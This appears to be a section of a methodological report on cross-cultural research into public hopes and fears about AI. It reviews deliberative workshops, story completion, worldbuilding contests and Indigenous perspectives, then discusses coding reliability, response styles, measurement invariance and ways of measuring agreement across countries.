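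The questionnaires give some idea of what the shared visions leave out. Fifteen per cent of the Germans were rather against using AI in the arts and another 20 per cent were neutral, yet the only group vision for the arts is enthusiastic. That group had chosen its subject, so it probably attracted people who liked the idea. Participants seemed content, giving an average of at least 4 out of 5 when asked how far the group's results reflected their own views. A group could also spend ten minutes writing a short minority statement.

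None of the conditions in the groups' worksheets concerns human extinction or machines escaping control. The questions were about schools, public offices and the arts, so this is very weak evidence about whether participants feared either.

### Later rounds in India, Mexico and Bolivia

By December 2024 the project had reached 284 people in six countries, according to Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures*. Instead of generative AI, some groups discussed facial processing, software that identifies or analyses people by their faces. They chose between its use by police in public spaces, by companies to watch people, and in social life.

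The responses on facial processing, the second subject, suggest that the format does not always produce approval. Depending on the country, 75 to 100 per cent of participants thought that it could be part of a desirable future, compared with 96 to 100 per cent for generative AI. So people who had doubts could express them, at least in the questionnaires. Indian and German participants were more critical than those from Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. India and Germany have little in common in wealth or religion, so a simple cultural explanation seems doubtful.

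The hopes for facial processing were mostly about public safety and convenience, while the risks included errors, misuse, and people changing their behaviour because someone might be watching. Binding rules, sometimes combined with voluntary ones, had the support of 96 per cent for facial processing and 93 per cent for generative AI. The Bolivians and the Nigerians put their trust in AI companies. Government ranked second or third among trusted institutions everywhere except Bolivia and Mexico.

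Ullstein and colleagues give detailed results on generative AI only for Nigeria, Japan and Germany, and Mexico appears only in the findings about institutions. The claim that citizens "across all countries" see generative AI as a way to make knowledge and services more accessible therefore rests on results from three countries.

### Critique, fantasy, implementation

The Austrian writer Robert Jungk developed an older format, the *future workshop*, with his colleague Norbert Müllert. They wanted ordinary citizens to have a say in plans that experts would otherwise make for them. It has three main phases:

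1. **Critique.** Participants list everything that bothers them about the present situation and sort the complaints into themes.
2. **Fantasy.** They turn the complaints into wishes and invent solutions as if money, power and law were no obstacle. Nobody may criticise an idea.
3. **Implementation.** They ask what stands in the way of the best ideas, what could be done anyway, and who should do it.

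A future workshop begins with a problem, whereas the Global AI Dialogues began with AI. Parents who complain that their children's classes are too large may invent an AI tutor, but they may also ask for more teachers. This makes the workshop better for finding out whether people want AI at all, but worse for finding out what they think about it, because a group might never mention AI.

The ban on criticism encourages shy people and strange ideas, but it also means that a group can leave the fantasy phase seeming to agree when nobody has been allowed to object. The disagreements come out in the last phase. The workshop on open-source AI that *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes wasn't a future workshop in Jungk's sense, but it followed a similar path from shared visions to practical steps. As participants turned their hopes into actions, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness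 in AI* reports, they split over four issues:

- whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something else;
- whether to open up more systems or make sure that people can use the ones already open;
- whether to require openness always or only under certain conditions;
- whether openness is enough without rules about how people use AI.

If the workshop had ended with the visions, its organisers could have reported broad agreement on "responsible openness". The same could happen with fears, since a group may agree that AI must never escape human control but disagree about who should control it.

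The organisers had invited leaders from several sectors, who probably knew the arguments about openness well enough to find the weak points. Other groups may need help finding them. Barnett and colleagues cite earlier findings of uneven engagement in workshops, and a confident speaker can easily persuade people to accept a vague proposal they haven't met before. To counter this, members could write down their objections separately before the group discusses how to proceed.

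### Continuing a story

In *story completion*, researchers write the opening of a story and each participant continues it. People can say things through a character that they wouldn't say about themselves, and they have to supply causes and consequences, which a one-word answer leaves out. They can also write alone, so that other participants can't talk them out of an idea.

A team at the University of Southampton used the technique in workshops about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of the opening began, "I woke up this morning and something extraordinary had happened with the AI agent." The other version replaced "extraordinary" with "awful". This is close to a symmetrical question about hope and fear, because the narrator,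 the morning and the agent are the same in both versions.

The hopeful and fearful versions aren't perfectly symmetrical. "Awful" can only be bad, but "extraordinary" might mean good or merely astonishing, so a participant could continue the hopeful version with a disaster. "Wonderful" would have been safer. The opening also favours sudden events in one person's life. Someone who fears that people will slowly forget how to write or think would struggle to make that happen overnight. An opening such as "Looking back over the past thirty years" would suit slow changes better, and a careful study would use both kinds of opening.

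The workshops were small and did not compare cultures. Eight people took part in the first and six in the second, among them priests, students, journalists and retirees. Besides completing stories, they built models of AI agents from Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how each agent might help or harm a community. Schneiders and colleagues discuss what they learned about the method but do not report the stories, so we can't tell whether the awful endings resembled one another more than the extraordinary ones did. To find out, a team could randomly assign the two openings to a few hundred people in each country and have local readers sort the endings without knowing which country each came from.

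The researchers acknowledge their influence on participants. They opened both workshops with an introduction to AI, including its possible future effects, because participants had different ideas of what an "agent" was. They ask whether a team from a computer science department can be objective about this, and answer, "No. Of course not." They recommend that researchers stay aware of their biases, but awareness doesn't show how strongly the introduction affected the stories. Researchers could measure this by having some participants write before the introduction and others after it, then comparing the stories.

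In a third workshop, 43 people, including officials, AI specialists and people from industry, received a workbook of ideas from the first two workshops and some of the 14 models. They judged whether each would work and placed it on a timeline from 2025 to 2035. None of the people who had invented the agents took part. Such a review is useful for engineers, but it lets specialists decide which of the public's hopes count as realistic, and they may be wrong because AI changes so quickly. Schneiders and colleagues say they would like to involve the same participants throughout in future.

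### Stories that cultures already tell

Researchers can also study the stories people already have. Many of the images people associate with AI come from films, novels and myths, and some stories influence the engineers who build it. In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of Mark Weiser, an American computer scientist whose vision of twenty-first-century computing strongly influenced research on how people use computers, but mostly reproduced the ideals of middle-class Americans. They reviewed influential work in the field and found that technology still drives most visions of the future, although a growing number of researchers challenge this.

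The Global AI Narratives project, which began at the University of Cambridge, aimed to widen the range of stories about AI. After its workshops, two of the organisers, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a book in which contributors write about the stories of their own regions.

Bing Song argues in her chapter that Chinese thinkers have been less alarmed than Western ones by the idea of machines surpassing humans. She attributes this to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions, which don't place humans above the rest of nature. In that view, a machine cleverer than people would upset the order of things less. Rachel Adams discusses the *ogbanje*, a spirit in Igbo tradition who is born as a child, dies and returns to the same family again and again. The *ogbanje* offers a way to imagine an intelligence that lives among people without being one of them, without drawing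 on Hollywood's robots. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White write about Japanese engineers who build companion robots "with heart", and about how claims of Japanese uniqueness benefit the people who make them.

These chapters suggest reasons that a survey could not have found, but they don't show that those reasons are right. Song's argument fits Dong and colleagues' finding that fear of AI in six jobs was among the lowest in China and Japan. But fear was also among the lowest in Turkey, where few people are Confucians. And a Chinese office worker may never have connected Daoism with her job. To test the argument, researchers could ask Chinese people whether humans rank above other beings and see whether those who say no are less afraid of superhuman AI.

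The larger problem with narrative research is that elites write most of the stories and scholars choose which to discuss. A critic looking for something distinctively Nigerian will pass over Nigerian teenagers whose idea of AI comes from *The Terminator*, though they may outnumber the people who connect AI with the ogbanje. A book with one chapter per region also makes regions look more different than they are, because editors don't give chapters to contributors who report that people in their region imagine much the same things as everyone else.

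### Worlds written to order

*Worldbuilding* means inventing a whole society in enough detail that stories could take place in it. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, ran a worldbuilding contest with a prize fund of up to $100,000. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had existed for at least five years. The rules also required an uneasy balance of power among the United States, China and the European Union, no major war or other global catastrophe, and a future that looked bright.

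Each entry needed a timeline from the present to 2045, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to set questions, and a piece of art or other media. The timeline made entrants describe the events leading to the future they imagined, such as world peace by 2045. Sanchez and colleagues find that much speculative work skips these steps and leaps to a distant future.

The winning and shortlisted worlds differed greatly in who held power. *Core Central* described global problems leading to more centralised control. *Peace Through Prophecy* presented new institutions as a source of hope, including markets in which people bet on the effects of policies. In *Hall of Mirrors*, AI had fragmented people's shared sense of reality, even though entries were supposed to depict a bright future.

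The contest offers some support for the view that people who all want to avoid catastrophe can still disagree about what a good future looks like. But its rules required a future without catastrophe, so the entries can't show whether the entrants would have agreed on which disasters to prevent. The contest also exaggerates the differences between their hopes, since people trying to win a prize for imagination will avoid the future they expect everyone else to submit. A matching contest about how the world went wrong by 2045 would be a useful comparison, because the pressure to be original would then affect hopes and fears alike.

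Entrants also needed plenty of free time, a taste for speculation and an interest in general AI. A farmer who doubts that such AI will ever exist could not have said so under the rules. The contest was therefore a poor way to learn what the public in any country wants, though it worked well for collecting detailed ideas.

### Indigenous Protocol and AI

Barnett and colleagues use a four-level scale of participation, in which organisers consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the work. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence workshops, held in Honolulu in 2019, came near the top. Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers from Hawaii, North America, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere in the Pacific led the discussions and wrote the results. The Indigenous media artist and scholar Jason Edward Lewis edited the resulting 2020 position paper, which contains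 guidelines, essays, stories, artworks and designs.

"Protocol" here means the customs for how to behave towards others, such as how to greet a guest or ask permission to gather plants. The participants asked what such customs would require of people who build AI, and what people and machines might owe each other. Several contributors rejected the idea that AI is merely a tool or servant, and considered whether it could join the web of relationships that already includes animals, rivers and stones. The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite, for instance, asked how to build a computer ethically, beginning with the minerals in it and the places they come from.

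Standard survey questions would misrepresent these views. Kite wants far more restraint before anyone builds an AI at all, but because she says that AI shouldn't simply obey people, she might look on a questionnaire like an enthusiast for autonomous machines. A list of fears that covers unemployment, surveillance and extinction also has no obvious place for the fear of disrespecting a new being or the land its parts came from.

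The guidelines start from the principle that Indigenous knowledge belongs to particular places, and the paper does not present a single view on behalf of all Indigenous peoples. Contributors put their own accounts side by side instead of negotiating a common vision. This is an unusually honest way to handle dissent, because readers can see where a Hawaiian and a Lakota view differ. It also makes the paper harder to use in an argument about consensus, since there is no count of who agrees with what.

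The participants were a kind of elite, mostly academics, artists and technologists, so we can't learn from their essays what most Lakota or Hawaiians think about AI. Some of their relatives may care more about jobs or a better internet connection. The authors could help settle this by taking the draft guidelines home to their communities and publishing any objections alongside them.

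## Comparing answers and measuring agreement

The Indigenous Protocol paper gives no count of who agrees with what. To get one, researchers have to sort answers into categories, check that people in different countries use rating scales the same way, and decide what they mean by agreement. Each step can make populations look more alike or more different than they are.

### Who sets the categories

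A team can choose its categories before reading the answers or draw them from the answers. Fixed categories make results easy to compare with earlier studies, but unexpected answers end up under "other". Categories drawn from the answers match them better, but mostly reflect the largest groups of respondents. Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's 2,000 or so interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa had shared a worry that nobody else raised. That worry would have appeared in 0.5 per cent of all interviews, whereas geopolitics, the smallest concern Anthropic lists, appeared in 2 per cent. A team can avoid overlooking such worries by drawing up a separate list for each region before merging them.

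Two people who read the same answers may also group them differently. The adjusted Rand index measures this by checking whether two coders put the same pairs of answers together, whatever they call the groups. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) reports an average index of 0.61 when GPT-5 and human coders sorted survey answers into categories they made themselves. Two careful coders whose groupings differ this much could disagree about which hope is the most common.

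Categories can overlap too. Anthropic's definition of concerns about autonomy includes people becoming passive, and its definition of cognitive atrophy includes intellectual passivity. A mother's fear that her son will let a chatbot do his thinking could fit either category or both.

### Checking the coders

The usual check is to have several coders sort the same answers separately. The raw percentage on which they agree is misleading when a category is rare. If two coders each marked 6.7 per cent of interviews as mentioning existential risk, but chose them at random, they would still agree on 87.5 per cent of interviews ($0.067^2 + 0.933^2$), nearly always because neither had marked anything. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

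$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb is to aim for 0.8 and not to rely on anything below 0.67.

For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each coded the same 100 texts for 14 tasks taken from political science. Alpha reached 0.67 on only three tasks. On one of the other 11, the coders gave the same label 90 per cent of the time, yet alpha was 0.37. They deliberately did not train together or discuss hard cases, so a normal research team would probably agree more.

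They also gave the tasks to 13 language models. All but the oldest agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another, and the models tended to disagree about the same texts the humans disagreed about. Clearer instructions for one task raised alpha among the humans from 0.27 to 0.64. So for a study of hopes and fears, writing precise definitions may matter more than choosing between human and machine coders.

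Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and people. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) reports a median score of 0.88 on a similar measure for three models that coded students' written answers, but stresses that this shows reliability, not validity. Three models trained on much the same text could all misread a Nigerian proverb in the same way.

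Fine distinctions are harder for a model than coarse ones. For a different study in 2025, Anthropic tested a sentiment classifier on standard collections of English text. It correctly classified 92 per cent of film reviews, which were either positive or negative, but only 68 per cent of tweets, which could also be neutral. The scale for the 81,000 interviews had seven levels, and many of the interviews weren't in English.

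### Errors that differ by language

Suppose a coder catches a share $s$ of the real mentions of a concern and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the other interviews. If the true share of people who mention the concern is $p$, the coder will report

$$x = sp + f(1-p)$$

If 20 per cent of people in each of two countries mention surveillance, a coder who catches 90 per cent of mentions in one language and 60 per cent in the other, and never marks a mention that isn't there, will report 18 and 12 per cent. The countries will then seem to differ on surveillance even though the same share of people mentioned it in both.

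The formula also shows how inaccurate the coding would have to be to produce a given result. Anthropic found concern about surveillance in 17 per cent of interviews in Western Europe and 7 per cent in East Asia. If the true figure was 17 per cent in both regions, and Claude never marked the concern where it was absent, it must have missed about 59 per cent of the East Asian mentions. A miss rate that high seems unlikely for languages as widely used as Japanese and Korean, so coding errors could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it.

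Differences in coding quality are hard to measure. Hartman and Törnberg (2025), in *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models*, compared a small OpenAI model with native speakers who had looked for attacks on opponents in European parties' Facebook posts. The model and the human gave the same label to 99 per cent of Irish posts but only 89 per cent of Hungarian ones. Hartman and Törnberg suggest that Hungarian is hard for language models, possibly because it isn't Indo-European. But attacks were much rarer in Ireland (2 posts out of 508) than in Hungary (148 out of 1,339). In both countries, a coder who marked no posts as attacks would have matched the human slightly more often than the model did. Only one person coded each country's posts, so some of the disagreements may have been the human's mistakes.

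Even modest labelling errors can lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. The risk was lower for large differences than for small ones, and today's models are stronger. But the errors hid real differences more often than they produced false ones. This is a particular danger in research on consensus, where a missed difference between two countries may be reported as agreement.

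If native speakers also code a random sample of answers in each language, researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ for that language and correct the reported share:

$$p = \frac{x - f}{s - f}$$

Checking the model against 200 human-coded interviews in each of Anthropic's 70 languages would require 14,000 human-coded interviews. Even then, a sample of 200 would contain only about 13 mentions of existential risk, too few to show how many the model misses. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) notes that researchers turn to models because good human coding is hard to get in many languages. A team that can check only its largest languages should limit its firmest claims to those.

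Vague replies need a separate check. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tested three models on German survey answers, notes that empty or nonsensical replies are common in any open-ended survey, and warns that coding by models can produce very different results from coding by people. Whether "not really" counts as having no concerns or as not answering could affect Anthropic's finding that 18 per cent of respondents in sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns.

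### Response styles

Ratings don't need coding, but populations differ in their *response styles*, which are habits of answering such as agreeing readily or avoiding extremes. These differences distort comparisons. If people in one country tend to give an 8 where others would give a 10, they will look less afraid of extinction than people elsewhere who feel the same.

Researchers can detect a habit of agreeing by including statements that contradict each other, such as that AI will create more jobs than it destroys and that it will destroy more than it creates. The questionnaire on general attitudes that Brauner and colleagues used in Germany and China allows a looser version of this check, because it had both favourable and unfavourable statements about AI. The Chinese participants scored almost the same as the Germans on the favourable ones (4.34 against 4.32) and slightly lower on the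 unfavourable ones (3.19 against 3.48). People who agreed out of habit would have scored higher on both. The Chinese participants also rated the 71 futures higher for benefit but lower for risk, so a habit of picking high numbers can't explain their optimism either, though a habit of giving favourable answers could.

One common adjustment is to subtract each person's average rating from all of her ratings, which leaves only how much she prefers one future to another. On average, the Chinese and the Germans rated AI that criminals misuse almost the same, at −50 and −47. But that was 70 points below the overall Chinese average and only 35 below the German one, so after the adjustment the Chinese appear to mind it twice as much. This correction would be fair if the Chinese ratings were higher only out of a habit of giving high ratings. If the Chinese really are more optimistic about AI, the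 adjustment removes a true difference between the countries, and the ratings alone can't show which is the case.

Researchers can learn more by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person, a technique called an *anchoring vignette*. For example, participants might read about Maria, who checks the news every morning to see whether machines will take her job, and rate her worry from 0 to 10. If Koreans typically rate Maria's worry at 6 and Brazilians rate it at 8, a Korean who rates her own worry at 6 is probably about as worried as a Brazilian who rates her own at 8. This works only if people in both countries imagine Maria in much the same way.

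### Whether a score means the same thing in two countries

Many surveys combine several questions into one score. *Measurement invariance* means the score measures the same thing in the same way in each population. Suppose a score for fear of AI averages three ratings from 0 to 10, for losing jobs, surveillance and losing control of machines. People in one country may be used to identity cards and rate surveillance 3 points lower than equally fearful people elsewhere. Their score will then be 1 point lower, although they are just as afraid of AI overall.

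To test for this, researchers assume that a person's answer to question $j$ depends on her underlying fear $F$:

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j F + e_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is how steeply the answer rises with fear, $\tau_j$ is where the answers start, and $e_j$ is everything else that affects the answer. There are three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- *Configural* invariance means that the same questions go together in every country.
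- *Metric* invariance means that each $\lambda_j$ is also the same everywhere, so researchers can compare how fear relates to something else, such as age.
- *Scalar* invariance means that each $\tau_j$ is the same too, so researchers can compare countries' average levels of fear.

Researchers force these values to be equal across countries and see how much worse the model then fits the data. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, runs from 0 to 1. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) requires, among other things, that the index change by less than 0.01 at the scalar step.

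*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) ran this test on a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Forcing the $\lambda_j$ to be equal barely affected the fit, but also forcing the $\tau_j$ to be equal lowered it by 0.015 when the researchers treated support as a single attitude. They could therefore study their main subject, whether people who like AI in general also support its military use, but a ranking of the nine countries by support would be doubtful. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) reports that a media literacy scale passed in the United States and Singapore, with a change of 0.008, but this was an easy case because both countries are rich and English is widely spoken in them.

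Passing the test doesn't rule out response styles. If everyone in one country adds a point to every answer, the shift appears in the model as a higher average level of fear, and the data still pass. Getting the same result after dropping some of the questions isn't enough either. *Conditional Values* (2026), which covers attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, got nearly identical results after leaving out 22 of its 192 components, but acknowledges that this doesn't show that the questions work the same way in every language.

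Some teams drop the countries where the model fits badly. This makes the remaining scores easier to compare but is risky in a study of consensus, because people in those countries may be the ones who think differently. The test also needs several questions about the same attitude, so researchers can't apply it to a single rating of one future or to counts of what people mentioned in interviews.

### Three meanings of agreement

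Once the answers are comparable, "people agree about AI" can still mean at least three things:

1. **Agreement within a population:** its members give similar answers. With categories, a good measure is the chance that two members picked at random gave the same answer. If a share $p_k$ chose category $k$, this chance is $\sum p_k^2$. With ratings, it is the average gap between two members.
2. **Similarity between populations:** their averages are close, or they put the options in a similar order.
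3. **Acceptance of a shared statement:** people in every population accept the same sentence. The figure that matters is the share in the population that accepts it least.

In this invented example, people in four countries rate a proposed ban on self-copying AI from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent), and anyone who gives it at least 6 would accept it.

| Country | Ratings | Average | Average gap between two residents | Would accept |
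|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half give 0, half give 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| B | Half give 0, half give 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| C | Everyone gives 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| D | Everyone gives 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A and B are each evenly divided over the ban, so their governments would struggle to defend it at home, whereas C and D could sign it right away. A researcher who compared only averages would miss this and report that A and B agree perfectly and that C and D are far apart.

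Two populations can look similar or different depending on whether we compare their average ratings or correlate their ratings. Brauner and colleagues' German participants valued the 71 futures 32 points lower on average than the Chinese participants did, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.63. The groups differed in how much they liked these futures but broadly agreed on which were better or worse.

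A pooled percentage is poor evidence that people everywhere agree with a statement. In the Global Dialogues, 87.4 per cent of participants feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI. If 2 per cent of the participants came from one country, everyone from that country could have disagreed and lowered the total by no more than 2 points.

### How concentrated hopes and concerns are

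Anthropic's worldwide percentages are enough to measure agreement within one population, the Claude users it interviewed. The sums below are the author's arithmetic, not Anthropic's. For the nine main hopes, the chance that two random respondents share the same one is

$$0.188^2 + 0.137^2 + \dots + 0.056^2 \approx 0.12$$

or about one pair in eight. The same sum for the 13 main concerns is

$$0.267^2 + 0.223^2 + \dots + 0.067^2 \approx 0.33$$

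Because people could have several concerns, 0.33 is the average number of concerns that two people have in common, not the chance that they share one. It rises when people simply mention more concerns, and would be 13 if everyone had mentioned all 13. The figures therefore don't show that fears are almost three times as widely shared as hopes.

To make hopes and concerns comparable, we can count mentions instead of people. Respondents raised an average of 1.94 of the 13 concerns. (Anthropic's figure of 2.3 presumably includes smaller concerns, such as bias and environmental costs.) Dividing each percentage by 1.94 gives that concern's share of all mentions, and the sum falls to $0.326/1.94^2 \approx 0.09$. That is lower than the figure for hopes, but having more categories also makes a match less likely. If answers were spread evenly, the chance of a match would be 1/9 for hopes and 1/13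 for concerns.

| | Hopes | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 9 | 13 |
| Sum of squared percentages | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Same sum after rescaling the shares to add up to 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Sum if answers were spread evenly | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Rescaled sum divided by even spread | 1.11 | 1.13 |

On this measure, hopes and concerns are both spread almost as evenly as they could be. Concerns appeared to lead only because each person could have more than one.

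The number of categories matters just as much, because a researcher can find as much agreement as she likes by making the categories broad enough. Anthropic also summarises the hopes more broadly, as making room for life, doing better work, becoming a better person, and making something or fixing the world. If we sort the nine hopes into these four groups, the chance that two people share a category rises from 0.12 to about 0.26, even though their answers are the same as before.

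The rescaling can't show which concern people would have picked if they could name only one. Anthropic says many people mentioned unreliability alongside other concerns, not as their main worry. Fears would be more concentrated than the table suggests if most of these people would have picked jobs instead, and less concentrated if their choices would have varied widely.

### What a fair test would need

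To find out whether fears are more widely shared than hopes, researchers need the same number of categories for both, at the same level of abstraction. "Personal transformation" covers both losing weight and falling in love with a chatbot, while "misinformation" is much narrower. One solution is to sort hopes and fears into a single list of topics, such as work, health, privacy, family and control over machines. Someone who hopes for a cure for cancer and someone who fears an engineered plague would both count under health.

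The symmetrical questions in the five-country design would also give hopes and fears the same answer format. Researchers could then calculate the chance that two random people give the same answer, both within each country and between countries. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of people in two countries who give answer $k$, the chance of a match between one person from each is $\sum p_k q_k$. If fears are more widely shared across cultures than hopes, this figure should be higher for fears.

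The test also needs ratings of how much people want or reject each outcome, and the hopes and fears should be equally extreme. If the list pairs human extinction with a slightly shorter working week, people will agree more about the fear than the hope, but only because the fear is much more extreme. A better match for extinction would be something like an end to most disease. Researchers should then compare the share of people who strongly want each good outcome with the share who strongly reject each bad one, using the lowest share found in any country for each outcome.

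Fears could prove more widely shared when measured by aversion but not when measured by salience, so researchers should report the two results separately instead of averaging them.

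## Whether hopes or fears are more widely shared

If people differ about good futures but agree about bad ones, people in different cultures should describe different ideal societies but reject the same disasters. Anthropic's interviews don't support this, since hopes and concerns were about equally varied once the counts were comparable. Most of the other evidence comes from psychologists who asked about ideal societies, national development, personal happiness, or good and bad things in general, rather than AI. Their work can show whether the claim is plausible, but people's hopes and fears may be less alike when the subject is a machine that can do almost anything.

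### Four ideal societies

In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2023) found mostly the same four ideal societies in samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and called them Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. The proportions differed between countries. The researchers hope these shared visions can give people from different cultures common ground for discussing how to reach a better future.

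An earlier review by two members of the team, Kashima and Fernando, in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, helps to explain why people might arrive at so few visions. It borrows from the historian J. C. Davis, who read English utopias written between 1516 and 1700 as answers to a single problem, that people want more than the world provides. There are only so many ways to solve it, and the four visions fit them fairly well:

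- **Futurist:** science and technology produce enough for everyone, with abundant energy, space travel, robots and AI, as in *Star Trek*.
- **Primitivist:** people go back to nature and want less.
- **Modern Green:** people use some advanced technology but live within nature's limits, with just enough to share so that nobody is poor.
- **Religious:** this is probably closest to what Davis called the Millennium, in which a god solves the problem.

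This counts against the idea that each culture has its own picture of a good society. A Futurist in Shanghai may have more in common with a Futurist in London than with a Primitivist in Shanghai. But the four visions also conflict, because a Futurist and a Primitivist can't both have the society they want in the same place. Even if half of all people favoured the Modern Green society and the rest were split evenly between the other three, two people picked at random would share a vision only a third of the time ($0.5^2 + 3 \times 0.167^2 \approx 0.33$). Sorting people into four types also hides disagreements within each type. A Baptist and a Buddhist could both want a Religious utopia but have different religions in mind.

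Some people fear the future that others hope for. Kashima and Fernando note that writers often present the scientific utopia as a dystopia, as Aldous Huxley did in *Brave New World*, where advanced science takes away people's spontaneity and power to act. Americans who were shown a Green utopia and a science-fiction utopia rated the Green one as warmer, freer, fairer and more peaceful, although the science-fiction one promised everyone material wealth. If asked what they feared, many Primitivists would presumably describe something like the future Futurists hope for, so their fears would divide them from Futurists as much as their hopes do.

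The people who think most about ideal societies may also be the furthest apart politically. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues analysed seven survey datasets from the United States and Australia, collected between 2015 and 2023. In the United States, utopian thinking was somewhat more common among strong liberals and strong conservatives than among centrists, while in Australia it was more common on the left. An American workshop that attracts people with a clear vision of the future could therefore contain more disagreement than a random sample.

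### The same list in a different order

People who agree on a list of aims may still disagree about which comes first. In *Preference for modernization is universal, but expected modernization trajectories are culturally diversified*, Krys, Capaldi and colleagues studied 2,684 people in Brazil, Canada, France, Hong Kong, Japan, Nigeria, Poland, Turkey and the United States. Participants rated how well each of 28 aims described a good society, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (exactly).

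In all nine places, people preferred what the researchers call modernising aims to conventional ones. The modernising aims include trust, education, ending poverty, and equality between men and women. The conventional ones are upholding traditions, religiosity, population growth, a strong military, and being stronger than neighbouring countries. The three groups of modernising aims averaged between 7.5 and 7.7, and the conventional aims averaged 5.2. Most participants were students, who may care less about tradition than older people do, but even they thought the conventional aims described a good society moderately well.

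The researchers also asked which of three aims was the most important. The answers varied enormously:

| Most important aim | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic prosperity | France, 9% | Nigeria, 60% |
| Good education | Turkey, 11% | Brazil, 73% |
| Health and long life | Brazil, 13% | Turkey, 56% |

These figures imply that a random Brazilian and a random Turk would name the same top priority only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if both chose among the three options at random. Yet people in both countries presumably want all three. Similarly, two governments could agree that AI should cure diseases, teach children and raise incomes, but disagree about which to fund.

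Krys and colleagues asked only about aims, but the same could be true of fears. People who all reject mass unemployment, constant surveillance and a machine takeover may disagree about which to prevent first. A researcher who had people rank their hopes but only rate their fears would therefore find more agreement about fears, even if people agreed equally about both.

The study offers some further evidence that cultures imagine different routes to a good society. For each country, the researchers mapped the aims so that two aims are close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The main axis, which separates modernising from conventional aims, was similar everywhere, with an average correlation of 0.77 between countries. The average for the second axis was only 0.23. Some of that difference may be noise, since a second axis captures less of the variation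 in the data. But Canada and the United States, the two countries in the study with the most similar cultures, had a correlation of 0.82 on the second axis, which noise alone would be unlikely to produce.

The list of aims included the Japanese ideal of being good enough in every respect without needing to be the best. It caused problems for participants in other countries, so the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. This was sensible, since people can't rate an aim they don't understand, but it removed one of the aims most likely to divide cultures.

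This literature also contains a hint of a shared worry. Krys and colleagues describe earlier work in which Australian, Chinese and Japanese people all expected development to make their societies more competent but less moral. This is an expectation rather than a stated fear, but few people want to live in a less moral society.

### How much of a good thing people want

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested an assumption behind most surveys of hopes, that more of a good thing is better. They asked people to choose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem, from 0 to 100. The first study covered 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and the second 5,650 people in 27. The average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third of people in the first study wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten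 chose the maximum for happiness, labelled "only happiness, no sadness ever".

This complicates the view that people agree about what to avoid. More than nine in ten people didn't want a life entirely without sadness, even though sadness seems like an obvious example of a bad thing. They may have thought that some sadness makes happiness worth more, or that a person who never grieved would be missing something. Either way, people who call something bad may not want to get rid of it.

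The researchers expected more moderate ideals in what they call holistic societies, which are influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions tend to treat good and bad as mixed together and always changing. The prediction held in both studies. In the larger one, ideals for people's own lives averaged 72 in holistic societies and 78 elsewhere.

A habit of avoiding the ends of a scale could produce the same gap, but Hornsey and colleagues have good evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. They also asked people to write down how many years they would like to live if a pill could keep them young. This question had no scale, yet the median answer was 100 years in holistic societies and 150 elsewhere. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are in Asia but aren't holistic by the researchers' definition, had two of the four highest averages for personal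 ideals. The figures for single countries are less reliable. Peru's median answer was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second.

When people chose ideal levels of friendliness, morality, equality of opportunity, safety from crime and other qualities for their society, the societies the researchers classed as holistic did not differ significantly from the others. Individual countries still varied about as much in their ideals for society as in their ideals for a person's life. In the second study, national averages for an ideal society ran from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines, and those for an ideal life ran from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. The results therefore don't show that people agree more about a perfect society than about a perfect life. Response styles may account for some of the variation, since South Korea came last on both.

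### More ways to be bad than good

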